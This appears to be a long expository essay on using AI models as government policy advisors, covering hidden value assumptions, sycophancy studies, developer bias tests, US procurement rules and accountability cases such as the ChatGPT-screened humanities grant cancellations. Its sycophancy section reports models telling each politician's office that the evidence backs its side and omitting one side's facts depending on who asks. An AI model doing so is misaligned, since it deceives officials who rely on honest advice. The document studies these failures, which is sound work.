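Suppose a lower speed limit would prevent one death for every 200,000 hours it adds to drivers' journeys. It is worthwhile only if preventing a death is worth more than that much of drivers' time, and governments value preventing a death very differently. In the early 2020s the US transport department used a figure of more than $11 million, and its British counterpart used about £2 million. A chatbot trained on documents from both countries could use either figure without telling the user.

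The recommendation also depends on which outcomes the advisor counts, and an advisor can leave some out without writing anything false. If the lower limit would also prevent ten serious injuries a year, valued at €300,000 each, the second row changes from −€2 million to +€1 million.

When costs and benefits arrive at different times, the advisor has to decide how much weight to give the future. Suppose the housing minister's rent cap would give sitting tenants €25 million in benefits now, but cost renters €100 million 30 years from now because developers would have built less. Discounting divides a future amount by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the yearly discount rate and *t* is the number of years. At 3% the future loss counts as €41 million today, so the cap does more harm than good, but at 7% it counts as €13 million and the cap is worthwhile. Data on investment returns can inform the choice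 of rate, but the choice also depends on a view about what people owe to later generations.

### The argument from inductive risk

Prices and discount rates are visible to anyone who looks for them, but the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953) that values also affect plain statements of fact. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

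Suppose the housing minister's advisor has to write either "supply will fall" or "the evidence does not show that supply will fall". Let *p* be the probability of a fall, *F* the harm of a false alarm and *M* the harm of a missed warning. Writing "supply will fall" has an expected harm of (1 − p)F, and not writing it has an expected harm of pM. The warning is therefore the better choice when:

p > F/(F + M)

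If an advisor wrongly warns that a rent cap will reduce the supply of housing, the harm falls mainly on tenants who lose the cap. If the advisor fails to give a warning that was needed, the harm falls mainly on people who later can't find a home. An advisor who thinks the missed warning is three times as bad will write "supply will fall" whenever the probability is above 25%, while one who thinks the false alarm is three times as bad will wait until it reaches 75%. If both put the probability at 70%, only the first will write the warning, even though both are honest.

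Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and leave other people to apply their own values. On this view, the advisor should report only "70%". Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that settling on 70% means accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is 70%.

Heather Douglas gave the argument a more practical form in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000). She pointed out that scientists make many uncertain choices before they reach a final probability. For example, pathologists studying whether dioxin causes cancer examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting the borderline cases as tumours risks needless regulation, and leaving them out risks harm to people's health. Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence is enough, but not to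 count as reasons for believing a claim.

Gregor Betz defended value-free advice in 2013 by arguing that scientists can hedge their claims until no reasonable person would doubt them. For instance, an advisor could report that the chance of supply falling is between 40% and 85%, depending on which earlier caps the advisor counts as similar. Hedging removes some hidden judgments, but a range that wide gives a minister little help.

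Jeffrey's reply is stronger for an advisor with a scored record. A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by stating the probability it actually holds, however harmful each kind of mistake would be. If an advisor tended to overstate the risk to housing supply, its calibration would eventually reveal this. But a good score doesn't show whether the forecast concerns the right event. A forecast of "a fall of more than a tenth within three years" counts a studio and a family home equally, so a minister who cares most about families might need a different one.

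### Models as budget planners and legislative advisors

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a national social budget among 12 areas. They collected 48 budgets, six from each model for Spain and six for Germany, and compared the averages with typical European spending.

| Area | Typical European share | Models' average share |
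|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | about 15% |
| Health | 25–30% | about 19% |
| Employment | 5–6% | about 11% |
| Housing | 1–3% | 8–9% |

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models follow public debate, where housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions. The design may also explain part of the pattern, because the prompts mentioned housing shortages in both countries and youth unemployment in Spain. The typical shares total nearly 100% without education, justice or the environment, which the models also had to fund, so some shortfall in pensions was unavoidable.

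A budget can differ from current spending without being biased, since a minister may want to move money into housing. But a government that cut pensions by two-thirds would break promises to millions of people, and an advisor should at least point that out.

The proposed budget depended heavily on the choice of model. For Spain, Claude allocated 25.6% of the budget to pensions and GPT-4o allocated 7.9%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each proposed almost the same budget for both countries, although the prompts described different problems. DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranged from 7% to 24% across six identical requests, so a minister who asked once could have received either figure.

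Such priorities can influence the people who read them. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe a 2024 study by Fisher and colleagues, in which participants divided a budget among four areas of government before and after talking to a model. The participants moved towards the model's political slant, even when it conflicted with their own politics.

In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked for the most likely official justification for each. They ran each model five times per proposal, and another AI model scored how closely each of the 450 resulting texts matched the real document. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 4.6 out of 5, while three versions of Meta's Llama averaged between 3.8 and 4.0.

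All the models did best on routine bills, such as those that carry out EU directives, and worst on bills with local political motives, such as one that set aside money for a particular religious institution. For bills with local political motives, they tended to give plausible reasons that weren't the real ones. Claude Haiku often found the right kinds of argument but supported them with wrong dates or invented article numbers.

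Lucau and Voicu conclude that ignorance of local context is a greater risk to legislators than a stable ideological lean. Their experiment is better evidence about ignorance of local context than about ideological lean, which it didn't measure. The scores also rose with the length of the text, so the AI judge may have rewarded longer answers. An official justification is the government's public case for its own bill, so a model that reproduces one well has shown that it can argue for a policy. That ability is useful to a minister, but it isn't evidence of neutrality.

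### Answers that change with the person asking

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user. Some adaptation to the user is appropriate, because a minister who puts tenants' security first should get recommendations that serve that aim. But an advisor should give her the same forecast it would give her opponents.

AlgorithmWatch found a failure of this kind in its small tests. A model received emails from two German politicians' offices asking what the evidence "most strongly supports" on AI regulation. The email from the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, favoured strong rules, and the one from the office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, raised concerns about burdens on business. The model told each office, with medium confidence, that the evidence supported that office's side. Because each email also stated the office's concerns, the example can't show whether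 the names alone would have changed the answer.

In another test, the group asked the model to rate the same argument for nuclear power, attributed to different sources. The argument scored 0.78 out of 1 when attributed to a university economics institute, but 0.58 when attributed to a foundation that opposes nuclear power. The model judged it implausible that the foundation would say this. A person might reasonably conclude the opposite, that an argument must be strong if it convinced an opponent. AlgorithmWatch stresses that such changes didn't occur in every test.

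Larger experiments confirm that wording matters. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. It put each question in both sides' vocabulary, for instance using "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. Changing the vocabulary reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of question pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed ones.

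Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%. Some reversals may be due to chance, since models sometimes contradict themselves even when the wording stays the same. But every model's average answer moved in the direction of the vocabulary.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also told models about the user. Describing the user as liberal rather than conservative shifted the models' answers by 0.6 to 1.5 points on a five-point scale, while the user's race, gender, age and education had little effect. These experiments mostly measured which position a model took, so they don't show how much its factual forecasts would change.

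Checking whether an answer omits facts is a more direct test of neutrality. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on invented news reports, each containing evidence for both the left and the right. The table shows how often a panel of three AI judges found that an answer left out one side's facts or arguments.

| What the model knew about the user | Answers that left out one side |
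|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% |
| Political identity only | 20% |
| Opinion only | 28% |
| Identity and opinion | 39% |

The models that reacted most to the user's identity tended to react least to a stated opinion. One of them, Kimi K2.5, even moved away from the opinion. A department that tested for only one of these effects could therefore choose a model that is highly sensitive to the other. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the AI judges' ratings of political stance agreed only moderately with people's.

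A minister's politics are public, so a chatbot that is told who is asking can infer her view even if she words the question neutrally. She could have an official ask the question twice without naming her, once in her party's vocabulary and once in the opposition's. If the answers differ, the framing affected at least one of them, but she still won't know which is better.

### Developers' own tests of political bias

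The companies that build the models also test them for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An OpenAI model graded the answers for faults such as one-sided coverage and political opinions presented as the model's own. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. It did well on neutral questions but less well on emotionally charged ones, especially those with a liberal slant.

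Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests even-handedness by comparing how a model handles opposite requests, such as one for an argument for the Republican position on healthcare and one for the Democratic position. Across 1,350 pairs of requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. GPT-5 also graded a sample and agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the pairs, but Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed answers that sounded neutral without doing what the user had asked.

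Each company chose its own definition of bias and used its own model as the main grader. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition. Models score higher on its measure when they treat both sides equally, which is sensible for persuasive essays but not where the evidence clearly favours one side. The measure also would not detect the problem with the speed limit, because an advisor could describe motorists' and safety campaigners' views at equal length and still base its recommendation on €20 an hour.

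Asking users doesn't solve this either. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some popular models, and trusted many of the models more after a small change to the instructions. Users can judge tone, but few would notice that an injury estimate was missing.

A score for the public version of a model may not apply to a government's version, because organisations that build their own tools on Claude can set it up to reflect their own values.

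### US rules for "unbiased" models

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids models to manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. It also forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

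*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget director, told agencies to put these principles into their contracts. Agencies may ask suppliers for the results of bias tests and for the standing instructions on how a model should answer when information is open to interpretation. Those documents would help any minister, whatever her politics. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

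The main objection is that the government demanding neutrality also decides what counts as dogma. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example, as Harper (2026) notes in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Supporters of DEI policies would call that a partisan judgment, and a supplier that wants federal contracts has a reason to adopt it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has loosened its wording. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the March 2026 draft named DEI and the June draft did not. The version GSA issued in the autumn mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Suppliers must now make "reasonable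 efforts" to have their models answer factually, but the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using a model at any time.

Neither version would reliably catch the hidden assumption about the speed limit. A developer whose model learned from its training text to value time at €20 an hour hasn't intentionally built in a partisan judgment. The model's advice can also include every uncertainty about the number of deaths and omit the fact that people disagree about the value of time.

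### Advice about the advisor's own maker

Developers have a more direct interest when a government asks their models about AI policy. A ministry might ask ChatGPT whether companies like OpenAI should need a licence to train large models, and OpenAI could gain or lose a great deal from the answer. Even without instructions to favour OpenAI, the model could learn the company's outlook from documents that staff chose for training, or from staff giving higher ratings to answers they agreed with.

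The two companies' bias tests don't show whether a model favours its developer, because they compare its treatment of the political left and right rather than of the developer and its critics. AlgorithmWatch's example concerned AI regulation, but the model agreed with whoever was asking, which isn't evidence that it favoured its developer.

An official could look for such a bias by asking the advisor about a rule that would mainly affect its maker, then asking the same question about a rule that would mainly affect a rival. Consulting the rival's model would also help where the companies' interests conflict. It would help less with a rule that all the companies dislike, such as strict liability for harm. On that question the ministry needs advice from people with no stake in the industry, and it should treat the models' answers like a submission from the companies.

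### Three remedies, tried on the speed limit

One remedy is for the advisor to state its value assumptions and show the result under several of them. This works well for the speed limit, because the table gives the minister a clear choice instead of a single recommendation. But a paper with six assumptions and three values for each would have 729 results. The choice of range can also mislead. If the advisor kept €3 million for preventing a death and tried only €10 to €14 for an hour, lowering the limit would come out ahead at every value and look like a safe choice. The break-even point of 200,000 hours per death prevented is more useful to the minister because it doesn't depend on any range.

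Some people would reject the whole table. Under Sweden's Vision Zero policy, which its parliament adopted in 1997, society should never trade life and health for other benefits. The advisor could not express that view as a price for an hour and would have to explain it in words.

Consulting several models is a weaker remedy. If three models all use €20 an hour and €3 million for preventing a death, they will agree on keeping the limit, and their agreement will hide the shared assumptions. The social budgets suggest this could easily happen, since all four models allocated much less to pensions than governments do. Disagreement is more useful because it gives the minister a reason to ask what each model assumed. Averaging the models' answers would mix their values without disclosing them.

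The strictest remedy is to confine AI to factual questions, in line with Christiano's division of labour between citizens and experts. The advisor would report 400,000 hours and two deaths, and the minister would choose the values. This takes the most important judgment out of the advisor's paper, but the advisor would still choose which outcomes to report, as the ten missing injuries show, and make the judgments about borderline evidence that Douglas described. An advisor that may not discuss values also couldn't warn the minister that the lower limit would mostly burden night-shift workers who have no bus.

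The transport minister can combine the first and last of these. She can ask for estimates and break-even points, ask separately which outcomes and groups the estimates leave out, and write down her own values before she sees any recommendation. If she then asks for a recommendation, she can compare it with what her values imply. If the advisor recommends keeping the limit when her figures favour lowering it, she can infer that it used a different price or counted something she hadn't.

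## Who answers for a decision made on AI advice

Suppose the housing minister drops the rent cap because her AI advisor gave a 70% chance that the cap would reduce supply, and thousands of tenants then face steep rent increases. Parliament can't dismiss the advisor, so the minister has to answer for the decision. But if she relied on advice she didn't understand, she may be unable to explain it, and parliament may be unable to tell whether she was at fault.

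### The four parts of accountability

Accountability is an official's duty to explain a decision to a body that can question, judge and sanction the official. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Mark Bovens, defines it in much the same way. Relying on AI advice can undermine both the official's ability to explain the decision and the body's ability to question, judge and sanction.

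| Part | What should happen after the rent decision | How AI advice can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The minister tells parliament why she dropped the cap | She trusted the forecast but can't say why it should be right, or she hides that she used AI |
| Questioning | Members of parliament test her reasons and ask for the documents | Nobody kept the prompt, and the supplier won't disclose how it trained the model |
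| Judgment | Parliament decides whether she acted reasonably | It can't tell whether the mistake was hers, her officials' or the supplier's |
| Sanction | Parliament or voters remove her, or a court cancels the decision | The punishment falls on a junior official who had no control over the advice |

When a minister relies on an AI forecast and the result is bad, parliament has to judge whether she had good reason to rely on it when she made the decision. The bad result alone doesn't show that she did anything wrong, because events that a well-calibrated advisor gives a 70% chance still fail to happen about 30% of the time. Parliament can judge her decision only if someone kept a record of the question, the advisor's answer and its track record up to that point.

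### The cancelled humanities grants

In April 2025 the Trump administration ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US agency that funds research, museums and archives. Groups of scholars and writers sued. In May 2026 federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. She used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how officials had chosen the grants.

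Congress gave the power to award these grants to the agency's chair, who must normally wait for advice from a council of experts and other citizens. But two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, decided which grants to cancel. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit for cutting spending, and had no experience in government, grant-making or the humanities.

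The agency's staff had already rated grants by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those staff had rated as unrelated. He gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the projects and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no and give a reason, in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither man read the grant applications.

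ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibition, for old recordings of Boston Pops concerts, and for an edition of ancient Roman laws. It also answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American war veterans, but no for a project in which veterans in West Texas would read war literature.

Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, received a spreadsheet containing these reasons but did not know that ChatGPT had written them. He asked Fox to spare projects that clearly had no DEI component, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then sent the cancellation letters with McDonald's typed signature. He had allowed them to use his name, which McMahon calls a "fig leaf".

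The letters told the people who lost their grants almost none of this. One version said that the grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, without mentioning DEI or ChatGPT. The government at first gave the court only 27 documents, none of which revealed the use of AI. After McMahon ordered it to complete the record, it produced about 3,700 more, including the material on ChatGPT.

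### What the court decided about ChatGPT's answers

The government argued that ChatGPT, if anyone, had sorted the grants by viewpoint. McMahon compared this with the excuse of a lawyer who files invented citations and then says, "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT." DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not give one example of Fox disagreeing with ChatGPT's reason and keeping the grant. McMahon concluded that when a government adopts AI classifications in its official actions, those classifications are "the Government's own" for constitutional purposes.

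McMahon found that the cancellations violated the right to free speech, because officials had ended grants over views they disliked or because the Biden administration had awarded the grants. She also found that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because officials had singled out projects for their focus on a particular race, religion or sex, and that DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. She barred the government from giving effect to the cancellations, but did not order it to pay out money or penalise Fox, Cavanaugh or McDonald personally.

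None of these findings depends on the use of AI. The cancellations would have been just as unlawful if Fox had sorted the grants by hand, though they might have been harder to challenge. ChatGPT wrote a reason beside each grant, and some of those reasons mentioned little except race. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, notes that such a "smoking gun" is extremely rare in constitutional cases. AI advice can therefore make officials easier to hold to account, as long as they keep their prompts and a court can obtain them.

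Ascher, a lawyer who writes about regulation, argues from the case that language models are tools and that agencies should use them only where responsible officials can meaningfully check the output. The advice is sensible but goes beyond the ruling, because McMahon didn't forbid agencies to consult chatbots or specify how carefully officials must check the answers. Ascher also writes that DOGE based all 1,400-plus cancellations on ChatGPT's output, but McMahon counts 1,057 grants that officials ended because someone had marked them as DEI.

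The ruling comes from a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it. The scholarly groups' own appeal concerns an earlier part of the case. They filed it in August 2025 after McMahon dismissed some of their claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. After winning on the grants, the American Council of Learned Societies said it was still pursuing claims about the closing of the agency's offices and programmes.

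### The rule against arbitrary decisions

McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations were also "arbitrary and capricious". Recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear that claim, and winning it would not have given the plaintiffs anything more.

Who answers for a decision matters for more routine uses of AI, which are less likely to violate constitutional rights. The Administrative Procedure Act requires US courts to set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary and capricious. In a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court explained that an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its choice. The agency fails this test if it relies on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to reflect expertise.

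The law professor Cary Coglianese applies this rule to chatbots in *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, published in The Regulatory Review. He asked ChatGPT whether the US Environmental Protection Agency should tighten its limit on ozone in the air. After further prompting, it recommended lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60. Coglianese argues that the agency could not lawfully adopt the new limit based on that answer. Officials would still have to review the health evidence, compare alternative limits, including the current one, and explain their choice.

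He thinks the law would let an agency rely much more heavily on a tool it had validated. An agency can validate a tool that performs the same task many times by comparing its results with what happened or with people's decisions. But the environmental agency sets basically one national standard for each pollutant, so it can't show that ChatGPT is usually right about such standards. If the housing minister ran a US agency, she could use the advisor's track record to defend relying on its 70% forecast, but she would need her own analysis to defend dropping the cap.

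In The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence*, legal research intern Arvind Salem argues that an agency can't be sure which factors influenced a model, so it can't rule out that the model used one Congress had excluded. Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't solve this, because the explanation may not match how the answer was produced. Suppliers also often keep their training data secret.

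Courts can't directly observe officials' reasoning either, so they examine the procedures officials followed. Salem doubts that examining procedures is enough for AI. He argues that governments have to rely on people but can choose whether to rely on AI, and that the oaths and whistleblower protections that encourage officials to be honest don't apply to a model.

They still apply to the official who uses it. If she checks the evidence and publishes her own analysis, a court can review that analysis regardless of what first suggested it to her. An agency can also rerun a model with one fact changed, a test it can't perform on a human adviser's memory. Salem's objection is therefore strongest when officials adopt an output without independent reasons for it.

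Some agencies may be heading that way. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that DOGE had built an AI tool to help eliminate about half of some 200,000 federal rules. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US transport department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Ascher says DOGE and other agencies have tried to use language models to undo large numbers of rules with barely any human oversight.

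The rule against arbitrary decisions covers repeals as well as new regulations. The 1983 case concerned officials who scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without properly considering whether to require airbags alone. An agency that lets a model choose which rules to cut could make the same mistake hundreds of times, and people affected by each repeal might have to challenge it separately.

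### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two older scandals show how governments have assigned blame when automated systems caused harm. Neither involved a chatbot, and the automated system did more of the work in one than in the other.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the scheme took yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. The Australian tax year runs from July to June. Suppose someone claimed benefits from July to December, then found a job and earned A$26,000 from January to June. The calculation would show an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when the person earned nothing. People then had to prove the government wrong, often with payslips from years before.

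The scheme unlawfully demanded more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. The software applied the averaging rule as officials intended, but the rule was unlawful. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that it didn't fit the existing law. A royal commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in 2023 that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected this finding. In 2024 a separate inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants, including two former department heads, had broken the public service's code of conduct.

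In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and often made them repay all their childcare benefits because of small errors. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring model to help choose which applications staff should check, and the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), staff who reviewed the high-risk files received no explanation of the scores. But the harsh repayments came from officials' strict reading of the law, not from the model, and the highest administrative court upheld that reading for years.

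A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next government. When so many institutions share the blame, a collective resignation may have little effect on any one person.

Robodebt is weak evidence about AI policy advice because officials let a fixed calculation generate debts, which is close to delegating the decision. The more relevant failure happened earlier, when cabinet approved the scheme without hearing about the legal problem. A minister who asks a chatbot to summarize her department's papers could miss a similar warning if the summary leaves it out.

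The Dutch model is a closer comparison, because it flagged files and staff made the decisions. Having staff decide gave parents little protection, since the staff couldn't tell why the model had flagged a family. A minister who can't trace a forecast to its sources is in a similar position, but she usually has more time and staff to question the advice, so she has less excuse for not questioning it.

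In both scandals, investigators could trace much of the harm to a written rule or risk factor, even years later. A chatbot's advice may be impossible to reconstruct if nobody saved the conversation and the supplier has since replaced the model.

### Blaming people who had no control, and excusing those who did

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the nearest person will take the blame when a machine fails. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming an operator who had only limited control over a technology protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched off after sensors failed, and the pilots took much of the blame, even though they suddenly had to fly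 by hand in conditions for which automation had left them poorly prepared.

If an analyst must approve 50 AI-written briefs a day and one contains an invented statistic, the department could blame the analyst for missing it, even though nobody could have checked all 50. Rules that require human oversight, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, could make this more common if Green is right that the people assigned to oversee AI mostly can't catch its errors.

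Elish's argument applies less well to ministers. The housing minister chose to consult the advisor and could have asked for more evidence or ignored the answer. McDonald is a harder case because he had little control over the cancellations in practice, and people outside the agency could easily have thought they were his decision. But the law gave him the power to make them, and he let DOGE use his name. It is fair to blame him for that, but not for ChatGPT's answers, which he didn't know he was reading.

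The opposite worry is that officials will use AI to escape blame for their own choices. The government's argument in the humanities case is a clear example. Coglianese describes another, in which DOGE used a language model to find veterans' health contracts it could cancel. The employee who wrote the code later said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." If the official blames the tool and its developer says nobody should have followed it, the people who lose a service may find that no one accepts responsibility.

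Calling something advice can also hide who is deciding. In another case, the government told the Supreme Court that DOGE was exempt from the freedom of information law because its role was purely advisory. McMahon found that DOGE had made the decisions at the humanities agency. A department could likewise call its chatbot a mere advisor while approving everything the chatbot recommends.

Both worries are easier to deal with if the department decides who is responsible for what before anyone relies on the system. The minister could answer for choosing to rely on the forecast and for the values behind her decision, and a senior official could answer for testing the system. The analyst could answer for checking the cited sources, but only if the department allows enough time for it. The supplier could answer for its claims about the system's accuracy. Poor testing still wouldn't excuse the minister,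 because she could have asked about it before she decided.

### Whether officials should have to explain ignoring good advice

So far the minister has had to explain why she followed the advisor. If the advisor has a better record than her department, she may do as much harm by ignoring it. Coglianese thinks US law already covers extreme cases. He argues that if an agency has validated a tool as better than the alternative, deliberately failing to use it would "almost certainly" be arbitrary and capricious. This is his reading of the law, and he cites no court that has applied it to AI.

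Tenants who suffer because the minister ignored a reliable forecast have as strong a moral complaint as tenants who suffer because she followed a bad one. If she had no duty to explain why she ignored a forecast, she could also ignore forecasts whenever they were politically inconvenient, and nobody outside the department would know.

But a duty to explain only overrides would encourage officials to follow the advisor even when they had good reason not to. Suppose the minister would get *B* times as much blame for a mistaken override as for following mistaken advice. Let *p* be the probability that overriding is right. If she cares only about avoiding blame, she will override when:

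B × (1 − p) < p, which is the same as p > B/(B + 1)

Suppose an official wants to avoid blame. If she would be blamed equally for wrongly overriding an AI advisor and for wrongly following it, she will override it whenever she is more than 50% sure it is wrong. If a mistaken override would bring three times as much blame as mistakenly following the advice, she will override only when she is more than 75% sure. Now suppose landlords privately promise her that they will keep renting out their flats, and she rightly concludes that there is a 60% chance the advisor is wrong. With the higher threshold, she would still follow its advice to protect herself.

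The minister should therefore have the same duty to explain her decision whether she follows the advisor or overrides it. If she follows it on an important question, she should say what evidence of its accuracy she relied on. If she overrides it, she should say what it missed or why its track record doesn't apply. The law behind the humanities grants treats human advice similarly. The chair must normally receive the council's recommendation before deciding on an application, but is free to reject it.

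Written explanations for ignoring AI advice take time, so a department could require them only for major decisions on which the AI advisor has a tested record. An official shouldn't have to justify ignoring a chatbot that nobody has shown to be reliable, or each of ten answers it gave to the same question. If a minister's reason is confidential, she could give it to a parliamentary committee in private.

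She would also owe different explanations for rejecting different parts of the advice. If she thinks the 70% forecast is too high, she needs to give evidence, and parliament can later compare her estimate with what happened. If she accepts the forecast but keeps the cap because she cares more about current tenants, she should state that priority openly, so that voters who disagree know what they are voting against.

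## How an AI advisor could be tested before it is trusted

The housing minister's department could test its AI advisor for months before anyone relied on it. The clearest evidence would come from comparing the advisor's forecasts with what later happens. Testing it on past decisions gives faster results, and checking its answers for contradictions works even when nobody will ever learn the correct answer. The department would need other tests for advice on contested policy and for how officials use the advice. Researchers have tried most of these tests separately, usually on general questions or in other professions. Combining them into one programme for a government department remains a proposal.

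### Forecasts on the department's own questions

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) say in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the ideal test is to ask about events that have not happened yet and score the answers once the outcomes are known. ForecastBench and Metaculus already do this with general questions. The department would ask its own questions, such as what rents will be next month, and have its officials answer them too.

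Officials should fix the model version, its instructions and its search tool before testing begins. The choice of search tool can affect accuracy more than the choice of model. In *ForecastGym* (2026), Tao, Li and Fan gave four language models recorded results from four commercial search services for 150 open prediction-market questions. Switching services changed a model's Brier score (a measure of forecast error) by up to 0.043, more than the gap between the best and worst models. Test results may therefore not apply if a department later uses the model with a different search tool.

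An average score can also hide how well an advisor predicts rare events, which may be what a minister most needs to know. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about events with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the rest has a Brier score of 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but does fairly well on the rest scores about 0.10, which looks better because lower scores are better. A minister worried about a housing crash might still prefer the first forecaster, so the department should report scores on rare events separately.

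Luck is harder to rule out when many questions depend on the same event. A forecaster who assumed that interest rates would fall could, if they did, score well for a year on questions about rents, permits and house sales. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing over several separate periods.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose one advisor is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions and another on 70%. If each answers a separate set, the number of questions each needs is:

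n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ (0.75 − 0.70)² ≈ 1,250

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size.

The department can often use fewer questions if it gives both advisors the same ones. How many fewer depends on how often exactly one advisor is right.

| Questions on which exactly one advisor is right | Shared questions needed |
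|---|---|
| 40% | about 1,250 |
| 30% | about 940 |
| 15% | about 470 |
| 10% | about 310 |

Two advisors with unrelated mistakes would disagree on 40% of the questions, so giving both the same questions would not reduce the number needed. Language models make many of the same mistakes, so comparing two models should take fewer questions than comparing a model with officials.

A department that scores 40 questions a month would need about a year to reach 470 and more than two and a half years to reach 1,250. By then the supplier may well have replaced the model. Larger gaps in accuracy take far fewer questions to detect, about 80 for each advisor when one is 80% accurate and the other 60%.

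These figures apply only if the questions are unrelated. If the questions come in groups of ten that share a cause, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the department needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many questions, or 3,500 for each advisor instead of 1,250.

### Replaying past decisions

A department can test an advisor's three-year forecasts without waiting three years by running a replay. It gives the advisor only what officials knew on some past date, asks what will happen next, and compares the answer with what did happen. A replay of a rent cap from ten years ago could produce a result in a day. *FedSight AI* (2025) reports a test of this kind, in which a system predicted the outcomes of 16 interest-rate meetings at the US Federal Reserve, a sample the paper describes as small.

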